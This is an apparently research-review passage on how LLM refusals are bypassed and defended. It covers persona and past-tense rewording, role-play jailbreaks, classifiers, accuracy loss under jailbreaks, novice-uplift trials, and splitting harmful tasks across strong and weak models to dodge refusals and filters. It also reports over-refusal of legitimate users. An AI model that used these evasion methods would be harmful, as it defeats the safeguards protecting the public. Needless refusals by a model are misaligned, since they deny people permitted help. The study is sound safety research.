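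The effect of claiming to be a researcher is harder to assign. The claim may make a model more inclined to help, as competing objectives would predict. But if the harmful requests in safety training usually state or suggest a bad purpose, a model might learn to refuse on that cue and answer whenever it is missing. The pilot's version with no stated purpose could tell these apart. Hadley gives no figure for it, but we can make a rough guess. DW puts usable answers at 32% overall. If that is the average of three equally large groups, and if usable answers and compliance amount to the same thing, the version with no purpose comes to

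3 × 32% − 17% − 42% = 37%

This is close to the 42% for researchers. It would mean that the models react mostly to an open admission of bad intent, and that claiming to be a researcher makes little difference compared with giving no purpose. The two measures may well differ, so the estimate needs checking against the full data.

Research on scientific misconduct also suggests that a respectable motive does little by itself to reduce refusals. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested eight models on original and rewritten prompts. When the stated goal changed from misleading others to improving a document, the refusal rate fell only from 44.2% to 41%, and the uncertainty range included no change. This part of the test used just 13 prompts. The models still recognised at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct. Asking whether an action was acceptable, instead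 of asking for help with it, made more difference, but that is a different request.

*SciIntBench* (2026) varied how openly requests described research misconduct. Models refused 79.4% of the most overt requests and 28.3% of the most covert, which used the kinds of excuses researchers tend to give themselves for questionable practices. Newer models generally refused more often, but the gap remained. Hiding the wrongdoing seems to affect refusals more than giving a good reason for it. Among the most overt requests, models refused users who seemed naive or misguided more often (90.5%) than users set on misconduct (76.2%).

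*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) likewise found that models gave more useful answers when tasks sounded benign, although its test also split the tasks into parts.

### Changed wording in newer models

If gaps in coverage cause some of these failures, developers should be able to close those gaps one at a time, and they seem to have done so for the older disguises. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four classified the answer as harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

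| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive reframing | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed methods of disguising a request worked about once in 600 attempts on Opus 4.8 and once in 2,800 on Fable 5. In 2023, a single encoding worked on more than a third of the prompts Wei and colleagues tried. The two studies used different prompts and judging, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

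Persuasive reframing has been harder to defend against, and its success rate varies more between models than that of any other attack. It succeeded about 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against its predecessor, Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the difference, but a newer release is clearly not certain to resist better. None of these rates are comparable with the pilot's much higher 42%, because the pilot tested mostly open-weight models on different requests and used a looser standard of success.

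In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that putting harmful requests in the past tense raised their success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, with 20 attempts per request. Extra training examples stopped the rewording from working on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that the rewording still gets past the safeguards of current image generators, which differ from those of chat models.

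Wei and colleagues predicted that bigger models and more data would not fix either problem, and later evidence mostly supports this. In a public competition that the UK institute helped to run, scores on a standard test of scientific ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies attributes the large improvements to targeted work by developers, such as extra training and separate classifiers.

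### Recognising harm and still answering

Role-play jailbreaks work on open-weight models, so researchers can study what happens inside a model during one. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, took harmful requests from two public benchmarks and placed each in four invented settings without disguising the request. Some of the settings were academic or professional, similar to the pilot's research version. Refusal rates in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters fell from 41–99% to 0–10%. For three of the models, the researchers also left out a short standard system prompt in the role-play condition, so the settings may not account for the whole drop.

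The researchers wrote a harmless twin for each request, on the same topic and in the same form. They then took the difference between the model's average activations on the harmful and harmless requests, much as Arditi and colleagues had. Call this difference r for the plain requests and δ for the requests inside a role-play. The score

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

is near one if the role-play leaves the difference as strong as before along its original direction, and near zero if little of it remains. They calculated ρ over the words of the request and again over the tokens that introduce the model's reply, just before it begins to write.

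When role-play overturned a refusal, the model's activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests while it processed the request, but most of the distinction had faded by the point where a refusal would start. In the later layers of three models, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 at the start of the reply when the model still refused. Zhao, Huang and colleagues had already shown that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. The new study finds where, in a role-play, the harmfulness signal stops influencing the refusal signal.

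Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the faded signal matters by adding the missing part back without changing the prompt. At the best settings, the models again refused every request that role-play had got through. When the researchers removed the signal from plain harmful requests, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. They had chosen these settings using the same requests they tested, which inflates the result. But in a later experiment on new requests, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in Llama with the outputs from a prompt without the scenario, and harmful answers fell by 56 percentage points.

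However, an edit that reversed the scenario's average effect also raised refusals of the harmless twins, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. It seems to have mainly restored a general tendency to refuse, rather than one specific to harmful requests.

On the whole, this evidence favours competing objectives over a gap in the safety training's coverage, at least for role-play. If there were a simple gap, we would expect the models not to detect that the request was harmful, but they did. It is still possible that the models learned to refuse requests they recognise as harmful, and that this did not generalise to role-play. The models are also small, so the result may not hold for larger ones. Encoded requests might work differently, by keeping the model from detecting the harm.

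### When answering is the right policy

All these tests count an answer as a failure. But a model that helps a researcher more readily than a self-declared attacker may be behaving correctly. Much dangerous knowledge also has ordinary uses, so a model that refuses everyone also fails people who need the knowledge for those uses.

People disagree about when a model should refuse an ambiguous request. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) asked survey respondents about seven requests that could come from an innocent or a malicious user. For every request, some respondents wanted an answer, some wanted a refusal and some were unsure. When the user wanted to know whether someone was manipulating them emotionally, 49.5% favoured answering. In the survey, 66.3% said a model had refused them something they considered legitimate.

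How much should a stated purpose count? By Bayes' rule,

odds of malice after the statement = odds before × (share of malicious users who would say it ÷ share of legitimate users who would say it)

Hardly any legitimate user announces a wish to hurt people, so that statement makes the fraction very large, and a model is right to refuse. A malicious user can claim to be a researcher as easily as a real researcher can, so the fraction stays near one and the claim is weak evidence of intent. A sensible policy would therefore treat the research version much like the version with no stated purpose, and decide both by how much damage the answer could do. If the rough figure of 37% for requests with no purpose is about right, the models in the pilot already treat the two alike. The objection can't excuse the content of some of the answers, which went well beyond what a web search would give and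 would be dangerous no matter who received them.

### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI responded to this problem by basing safety training on the content of the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* begins with two requests for the same technical figures about lighting pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with conventional refusal training, fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The newer policy restricts answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may give general information on a sensitive subject but must leave out the details someone would need to act on it.

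During reinforcement learning, each answer earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the policy scores zero for safety and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but does little for the user, so it earns little. Suppose that a general overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. It earns 0.6, more than either of the others. Helpfulness also includes offering safer alternatives, so a refusal that explains itself and points somewhere useful can do well.

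Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores eases the conflict between the two objectives, because a very helpful answer can't make up for a safety score of zero, as it could if the developer added the scores. Some conflict remains in the middle of the scale. A complete answer with a borderline safety score of 0.7 would get a higher reward than the overview, so much depends on how strictly the grader marks borderline cases.

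OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. It compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, because it didn't just refuse. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the other model, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

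In the comparison of released models, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also usually milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training, and the two experimental models were equally safe on the same biology prompts, so the new reward shouldn't be credited with all of GPT-5's improvement.

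OpenAI ran this evaluation on its own models, and a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic is an easier test than prompts from a determined attacker. The stated purpose also still matters, because under the policy the model should decline when a user clearly expresses a wish to do harm, even if the information is general enough to give anyone else. A test like the terrorism pilot would therefore still show a gap between the openly harmful and research versions. The gap should shrink for the most dangerous details, which the model is supposed to withhold from everyone. Like ordinary refusal training, the method doesn't require the model to forget those details.

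### Classifiers around the model

Developers also use separate AI systems, called classifiers, to catch what a model's own refusals miss. An input classifier checks the request and an output classifier checks the answer, and either can stop the exchange. Classifiers aren't trained to help the user, so a respectable stated purpose is less likely to get a dangerous request past them. Reframing the request works even less well against an output classifier, because a dangerous answer contains much the same detail whatever reason the user gave.

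Anthropic relied on classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. They screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and copying the model's abilities into a competing model. When they flag a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. In biology and chemistry, the classifiers divert most requests, whether harmful or not. Changing the stated purpose can do little there because the classifiers respond to the subject of the request.

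Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5's safeguards work well in the areas they cover. An outside partner sent the model harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. In over 1,000 hours of testing, bug bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

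The safeguards also affect people with harmless requests. Anthropic reports that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and admits that they sometimes catch benign ones. It doesn't say what share of flagged sessions are benign, but the share is probably high, because few users are malicious. If one session in 1,000 were malicious and the classifiers caught all of them, then at a trigger rate of 5%, 98 out of every 100 flagged sessions would be innocent. Most users never see a notice, while a biologist may find that a weaker model answers most of a day's questions. Anthropic planned to lift the biology safeguards for a small number of selected researchers, so that their access would depend on a claim the company had checked instead of one that anyone can type.

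Classifiers can also miss the same requests as the models they guard. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the input filters on OpenAI's early o1 models blocked 78% of direct harmful requests but only 27% of past-tense versions. Wei and colleagues had warned that a filter weaker than the main model may miss a disguised request that the main model understands. A classifier also helps only with the subjects its developer chose. In Franco's tests, both Fable models almost never complied with requests to develop exploits or ransomware, but Fable 5.1 was much weaker on psychological manipulation and white-collar crime, which are not among the areas Anthropic listed for Fable 5. The tests did not separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the models' own refusals.

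Protection now varies widely between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports that two of four leading models withstood all its automated attacks, and estimates that breaking them would cost more than $14,000. The other two could be broken for under $300. By the end of 2025 the UK institute had broken every model it had tried, in minutes to hours. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked recent models to argue for extreme positions, without using a jailbreak. Models from two developers almost never complied, while one from a third complied with almost any request.

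## How well do models perform when an indirect request gets an answer?

A model that refuses a direct request will often answer an indirect one, but counting the answers does not measure their quality. Instructions can be detailed and sound confident but still be wrong, for example because a step is missing or a quantity is made up. The quality of the answers helps to show whether refusal training damaged a capability or only blocked access to it.

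### Why harmful answers are hard to grade

Researchers can't test dangerous instructions by following them, and judging them by reading takes an expert. Most studies have another language model grade the answers, but that model may not know the subject. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) add in *The Jailbreak Tax* that a grade means little without a baseline. A poor answer about explosives could mean that the jailbreak made the model less accurate, or that the model never knew much about the subject.

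StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, grades the quality of an answer as well as whether the model gave one. A refusal scores zero, and any other response scores according to how specific and convincing it is, as described in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026). Mu compared six automatic graders with human labels on two sets of responses to jailbreaks. StrongREJECT's method agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other, and only one grader did better.

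But a convincing answer can still be false. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 154 answers to harmful requests from models that had chosen to give a false answer instead of refusing. StrongREJECT's method counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, four other graders counted between 57% and 82%, and the paper's own grader, which checks each step against web sources, counted 42.2%. Nobody separately confirmed that every answer was false, so the graders may have been right about some of them. In the same study, StrongREJECT's method agreed with human labels on 92.0% of a different set, so close agreement with people evidently doesn't mean a grader can spot false answers.

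Graders also often fail to notice when steps are in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues reordered everyday how-to instructions so that they could no longer work, and StrongREJECT's method changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the instructions it had first accepted.

One study used its own grader to recheck answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The grader rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled answers from three of the benchmarks and none from the fourth. The grader makes mistakes too, so some of the rejected answers may have been labelled correctly. Still, many published jailbreak success rates probably overstate how much useful help the models gave.

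### Training models to refuse mathematics

Nikolić and colleagues avoided the grading problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They measured how accurately a model answered biology or mathematics questions, then made it refuse such questions. They then used a jailbreak to get past the refusals and measured its accuracy again.

The researchers produced refusals in three ways. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 models standing instructions not to answer questions on the subject, and they also fine-tuned the two smaller Llama models on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 examples that included refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on Anthropic's existing refusal training. They used GPT-4o to reword school mathematics problems to mention crimes or weapons, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. They also tested versions about things like mythical creatures, to avoid mistaking the effect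 of unusual wording for an effect of the jailbreak.

The jailbreak tax is the fraction of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when it answers under a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy when answering) / baseline accuracy

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right before it is trained to refuse them. After the training, a jailbreak gets it to answer 50 of the questions, 30 of them correctly. Its accuracy when answering is 30/50, or 60%, so the tax is (80 − 60)/80 = 25%. The 50 questions it still refuses lower the jailbreak's success rate but don't count towards the tax. The tax therefore separates capability from willingness to answer, unless the model answers mainly the easy questions.

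Nikolić and colleagues tried eight jailbreak methods on five test sets and found that models lost between almost none and 92% of their accuracy. Overriding the standing instructions caused no measurable loss, and fine-tuning the refusals away caused little. The largest losses came from methods in which another language model rewrote the request repeatedly until the target answered. One of these cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, which would take it from 93.9% to about 8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy.

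How often a method got past refusals was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost. Some methods succeeded equally often but differed widely in how many of the answers were right. Harder questions didn't clearly increase the accuracy loss, and the two methods that reduced accuracy most did the most damage on the easiest mathematics. For most methods, the loss was about as large for the Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for those with 8 and 70 billion.

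Earlier benchmarks disagreed about whether jailbreaks make a model less capable. According to Nikolić and colleagues, StrongREJECT found that jailbreaks lowered scores on ordinary exam questions, while AgentHarm (2024), which tests models on harmful tasks with several steps, found little loss. AgentHarm tried only one jailbreak method. The loss varies from nothing to 92% depending on the method, so two benchmarks using different methods could easily reach opposite conclusions.

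The jailbreaks that reduced accuracy least help show whether refusal training itself damages a model. No prompt can restore an ability that training has removed, so if the training had done much damage, every jailbreak should have shown a loss. Nikolić and colleagues conclude that it did little or no damage. But standing instructions don't change a model's parameters, so they could not have damaged its knowledge. For the fine-tuned models, the paper's main evidence is that a second round of fine-tuning restored their accuracy. That round used questions with correct answers, so it could have retaught some of what the models had lost. The experiment shows more clearly that getting past a refusal need not make a model less accurate.

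### Smaller losses in stronger models

In the largest study of this loss so far, from Anthropic, Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which they also ran at maximum reasoning effort. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, including bug bounty participants. Nineteen disguise the request's text, and the other nine mostly use role-play or added instructions.

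The researchers applied each jailbreak to five multiple-choice tests, mostly on biology, and compared the scores with those from asking the same questions plainly. They tried ten ways of prompting for the answer and kept the best score for each combination of model, jailbreak and test. They calculated accuracy over all questions, including any the model failed to answer, so their measure of loss differs slightly from the jailbreak tax.

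On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the jailbroken scores averaged over the methods:

| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 (maximum), plain | Opus 4.6 (maximum), jailbroken | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 39% | 92.4 | 87.3 | 6% |
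| WMDP Bio (knowledge related to biological weapons) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 33% | 89.9 | 87.8 | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology problems) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 32% | 71.9 | 67.4 | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 30% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 31% | 97.0 | 73.2 | 25% |

Most of Opus's 7.7% loss comes from the cloning test, and its losses on the other four average about 3.5%. The cloning questions are long, and the typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to each. The 97.0% baseline is the best of ten attempts, and the published scores suggest the test has only 33 questions, so the baseline may be a few points too high.

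For someone seeking dangerous help, a jailbroken model's remaining accuracy matters more than the fraction it lost. On all five tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored higher under a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized Claude model from 2025, did when asked directly.

Much of the accuracy loss in weaker models seems to come from trouble reading the question. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found that accuracy closely tracked how well the models recovered the disguised text. Opus 4.5 could read some disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that added more text also reduced accuracy more. These results are consistent with the knowledge being intact and the wording making it harder to use.

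Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall. The researchers roughly estimated how much reasoning a test requires by measuring how much accuracy rose when a model reasoned before answering without a jailbreak. The gain was about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 1 point on WMDP Bio. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. The researchers call this pattern suggestive because they used only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

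A preliminary test on longer tasks found much larger drops in performance. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, searching for information and handing parts of the work to copies of itself. Its average score without a jailbreak was 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, though one reduced it by only 1.7% and another by about 76%. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks from methods designed for single questions, and the agent often failed to keep its work disguised, which it would have to do to get past a monitor. The drop might be smaller with better-adapted jailbreaks, but larger if the agent fully disguised its work.

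Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbreak can beat the best safeguards without greatly reducing the quality of a model's answers. On the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers, one automated attack got 92–100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifier and reduced accuracy on the harmless tests by less than 5%. Accuracy was no lower with versions of the attack that evaded the classifier better. The models did much worse in the agent test when the attack was used, apparently because the added text distracted the agent from its instructions. The researchers advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable.

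### Why the studies disagree about model size

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models did no better under jailbreaks, while Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models did much better. Part of the difference may be that the two sets of models overlap very little in ability. On WMDP's biology questions, the largest Llama scored 82.8% when asked plainly, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, scored 82.2%. The studies prompted the models differently, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that these two models are about equally able. Haiku also lost a lot of accuracy under jailbreaks, so perhaps losses only start to shrink in models more capable than these two.

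The studies also altered the questions in different ways. When another model rewrites a question, it can drop or distort a detail, and then even a perfect model would answer the wrong question. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, but it may not always have followed that instruction. The jailbreaks in the Anthropic study convert each question by a fixed procedure, so a sufficiently capable model can usually recover the original. As models get better at reading disguised questions, the losses caused by the disguise should shrink, but any losses caused by garbled questions should not.

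Keeping the best of ten prompting strategies also helped the stronger models more. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when asked for the answer directly, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort most often did best when told to work out what the question was before answering. Using only one strategy would have made the losses look larger for most jailbreaks. An attacker could also try several strategies, but would find it harder to tell which worked best without an answer key. Testing them first on harmless questions would partly solve this.

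Maximum reasoning effort also matters. Without it, Opus 4.6 lost about 11% on average, calculated from its published scores, almost the same as Opus 4.5. How the two studies count refusals can't explain why Opus did so well, because counting unanswered questions as wrong can only make the losses larger.

So there is probably no single jailbreak tax for a model or a method. Claude's results are the better guide to the strongest current models, at least for short questions, but nobody has yet tested the same methods and prompting on a wide range of models from both families.

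### What harmless questions can miss

Both research teams assume that a model loses about as much accuracy on a harmful question as on a harmless one. Zhu and colleagues used questions that the models would normally answer, so their tests measured the accuracy lost to unusual wording but not the accuracy lost in overcoming a refusal. Wu and colleagues found that models sometimes respond to truly harmful requests with deliberate errors, which a test made of harmless questions would probably not reveal. Nikolić and colleagues did overcome refusals, but mostly ones they had created themselves, and real safety training may have different effects.

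The multiple-choice format makes the losses look smaller. Guessing on WMDP's four options gives 25%, so a model that understood nothing could still keep part of its score. Subtracting 25 points from both of Haiku's scores raises its loss on that test from 33% to

(57.2 − 30.1) / 57.2 = 47%

For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the same correction raises the loss only from 2% to 3%. The correction is rough because a jailbroken model may not give a valid answer. Some of the prompting strategies also left the answer choices undisguised, which could help the model even when it had not fully understood the question. A request for real instructions would not include answer choices.

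Anthropic ran the later study and tested only its own models. It has little obvious reason to exaggerate how capable they remain after a jailbreak, but other developers' models may behave differently.

### From accurate answers to practical help

An accurate answer helps only if the person who receives it can use it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little biology experience on difficult questions and computer-based tasks. Some used AI and others had only the internet. After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes participants with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

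On several tests, models working alone did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. The study had only 57 participants and assigned only some of them at random, so how much AI helped the novices is uncertain. But people don't always seem to get the full benefit of a model's ability, even on tasks done on a computer.

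Laboratory work adds further obstacles. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other half only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

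With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish. At the lower rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those four differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

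The top of that range is a rough upper limit on how much a jailbreak could have helped a similar novice in mid-2025. These participants had no classifiers to get past and no reason to disguise their questions, so someone who had to jailbreak the same models would probably have received no better help. The limit does not apply to experts, specialised tools or later models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects outside the trial setting.

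*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The small benefit had at first seemed to be a matter of practical skill, which is hard to teach through text alone. On one task, the original analysis credited 56 participants with choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, and the success rate among those 29 was 41%. They may have been more able than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. The paper reports that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a trial with newer models might well find a larger benefit.

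The UK AI Security Institute has reported more success in the laboratory than the trial did. Non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. These findings are compatible with the trial's result, because planning an experiment comes before carrying it out, and some novices in the trial also succeeded, both with and without AI.

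*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from AI on complete attacks were mostly not statistically significant, even though good advice should be easier to put into practice when no laboratory is needed. RAND ran this randomised trial for the UK institute with 157 participants and models released in 2025. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technically skilled participants who finished by 5 points. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of these needed three or more follow-up requests.

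## Can permitted answers be combined into help the model would refuse?

A jailbreak has to get past a model's refusals, but a user who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts may never trigger one. The refusals can therefore work as the developer intended and still not prevent the harm.

### What two models can do together

Developers often train their strongest models to refuse harmful requests, while the models that comply tend to be too weak to do much damage. Each model can therefore look safe when tested alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, pointed out that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A user can give the hard part to a strong model, which has no harmful request to refuse, and the easy part to a weak model that complies.

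They tested this on 300 requests for working code with a deliberate security flaw. The strong models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, and the weak ones were five open-weight models. The table compares each weak model's best score alone with its score when it worked with Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the three:

| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% |
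| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Opus scored zero on its own because it refused. The often-quoted jump from about 3% to 43% is the largest in the table, and Mixtral gained only 6 points. Having each model do both parts itself helped little or not at all, so the gain came from combining two models, not from splitting the task. GPT-4 judged the code and another model wrote the tasks, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

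A weak model can also split the task. In a test of manipulative social media posts, Jones and colleagues found that combining models raised success by 5% when the posts targeted one simulated person and by 33% when they had to work on two at once. The difference suggests that a strong model's help matters more on harder tasks.

### How much a set of answers gives away

A violation rate counts harmful answers, and a successful decomposition may not contain any. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring instead how much a set of permitted answers tells someone about a forbidden one. They used multiple-choice questions and had a small language model play the attacker. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before consulting the strong model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. Then

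leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence in the correct answer has grown. It is the same for a rise from 10% to 90% as for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, since both are ninefold, but after the second rise the attacker is still almost certain to be wrong. Multiplying by p₁ accounts for this difference. With natural logarithms, the first rise scores 1.98 and the second 0.02. If the answers make the attacker less confident in the truth, the leakage is negative.

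In the experiment, small models questioned a larger one about biology and chemistry, while a safety filter screened the requests and replies. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage on biology was 0.95 when it asked separate questions (decomposition) and 0.43 when it used a standard jailbreak. With Llama 8B, the figures were 0.59 and 0.28. The differences in chemistry were smaller, and the one for Mistral could be due to chance. Decomposition also set off the filter less often. Out of the roughly six exchanges each method typically used, the filter flagged an average of 0.03 to 0.34 for decomposition and 0.13 to 2.07 for the jailbreak.

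The same framework shows how tightly a provider must restrict each answer to limit total leakage. Suppose a provider guarantees that no single answer leaks more than ε on average. If the answers don't depend on one another, k answers together leak at most k × ε. If they do, the limit includes an extra term and is higher. To keep the total at or below L, the provider must therefore set ε to L/k or less.

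Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple way to enforce the limit. The provider returns the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank, where

t = ε / (the most that any one answer could leak)

or 1 if that is smaller. Suppose the worst possible answer would leak 0.5, and the provider wants 100 answers to leak no more than 0.5 in total. Then ε is 0.005 and t is 1%, so an honest user would get a real answer once in every hundred attempts.

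No company would run an assistant like that, and a provider that could tell questions apart would not need to treat them all as the worst case. However, a more general theorem in the paper caps how much an honest user can learn under any method that enforces the limit, not just random blanks. The cap is low when the honest user's question is close to a forbidden one, so a vaccine researcher could lose a lot. It is higher when the answers lead an attacker towards harmless conclusions or when the questions differ, so someone asking about cooking would lose little.

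### Measuring misuse uplift

An attacker who already has a capable model may not need the strong one. What the strong model adds is called misuse uplift:

misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

This definition comes from Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. To measure uplift they needed new questions, because leading models answered almost everything in an older set without refusing. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to make them more dangerous, and then applied three filters:

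- Several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which suggested that the question had one.
- Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have strong safety training, had to refuse the question.
- Weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts.

The first filter left 4,042 questions, and the second left 1,227. The final set, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, had 50 questions on biology, and the researchers made another 15 on cybersecurity. Among ten models that rarely refused, scores on the biology questions closely followed general ability in biology (a correlation of 0.94), so the questions seem to test knowledge.

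The researchers then compared direct requests, several jailbreaks and two versions of decomposition. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote the separate questions and combined the answers. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly, using the best jailbreak and the better version of decomposition for each model:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Asked in parts |
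| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 |

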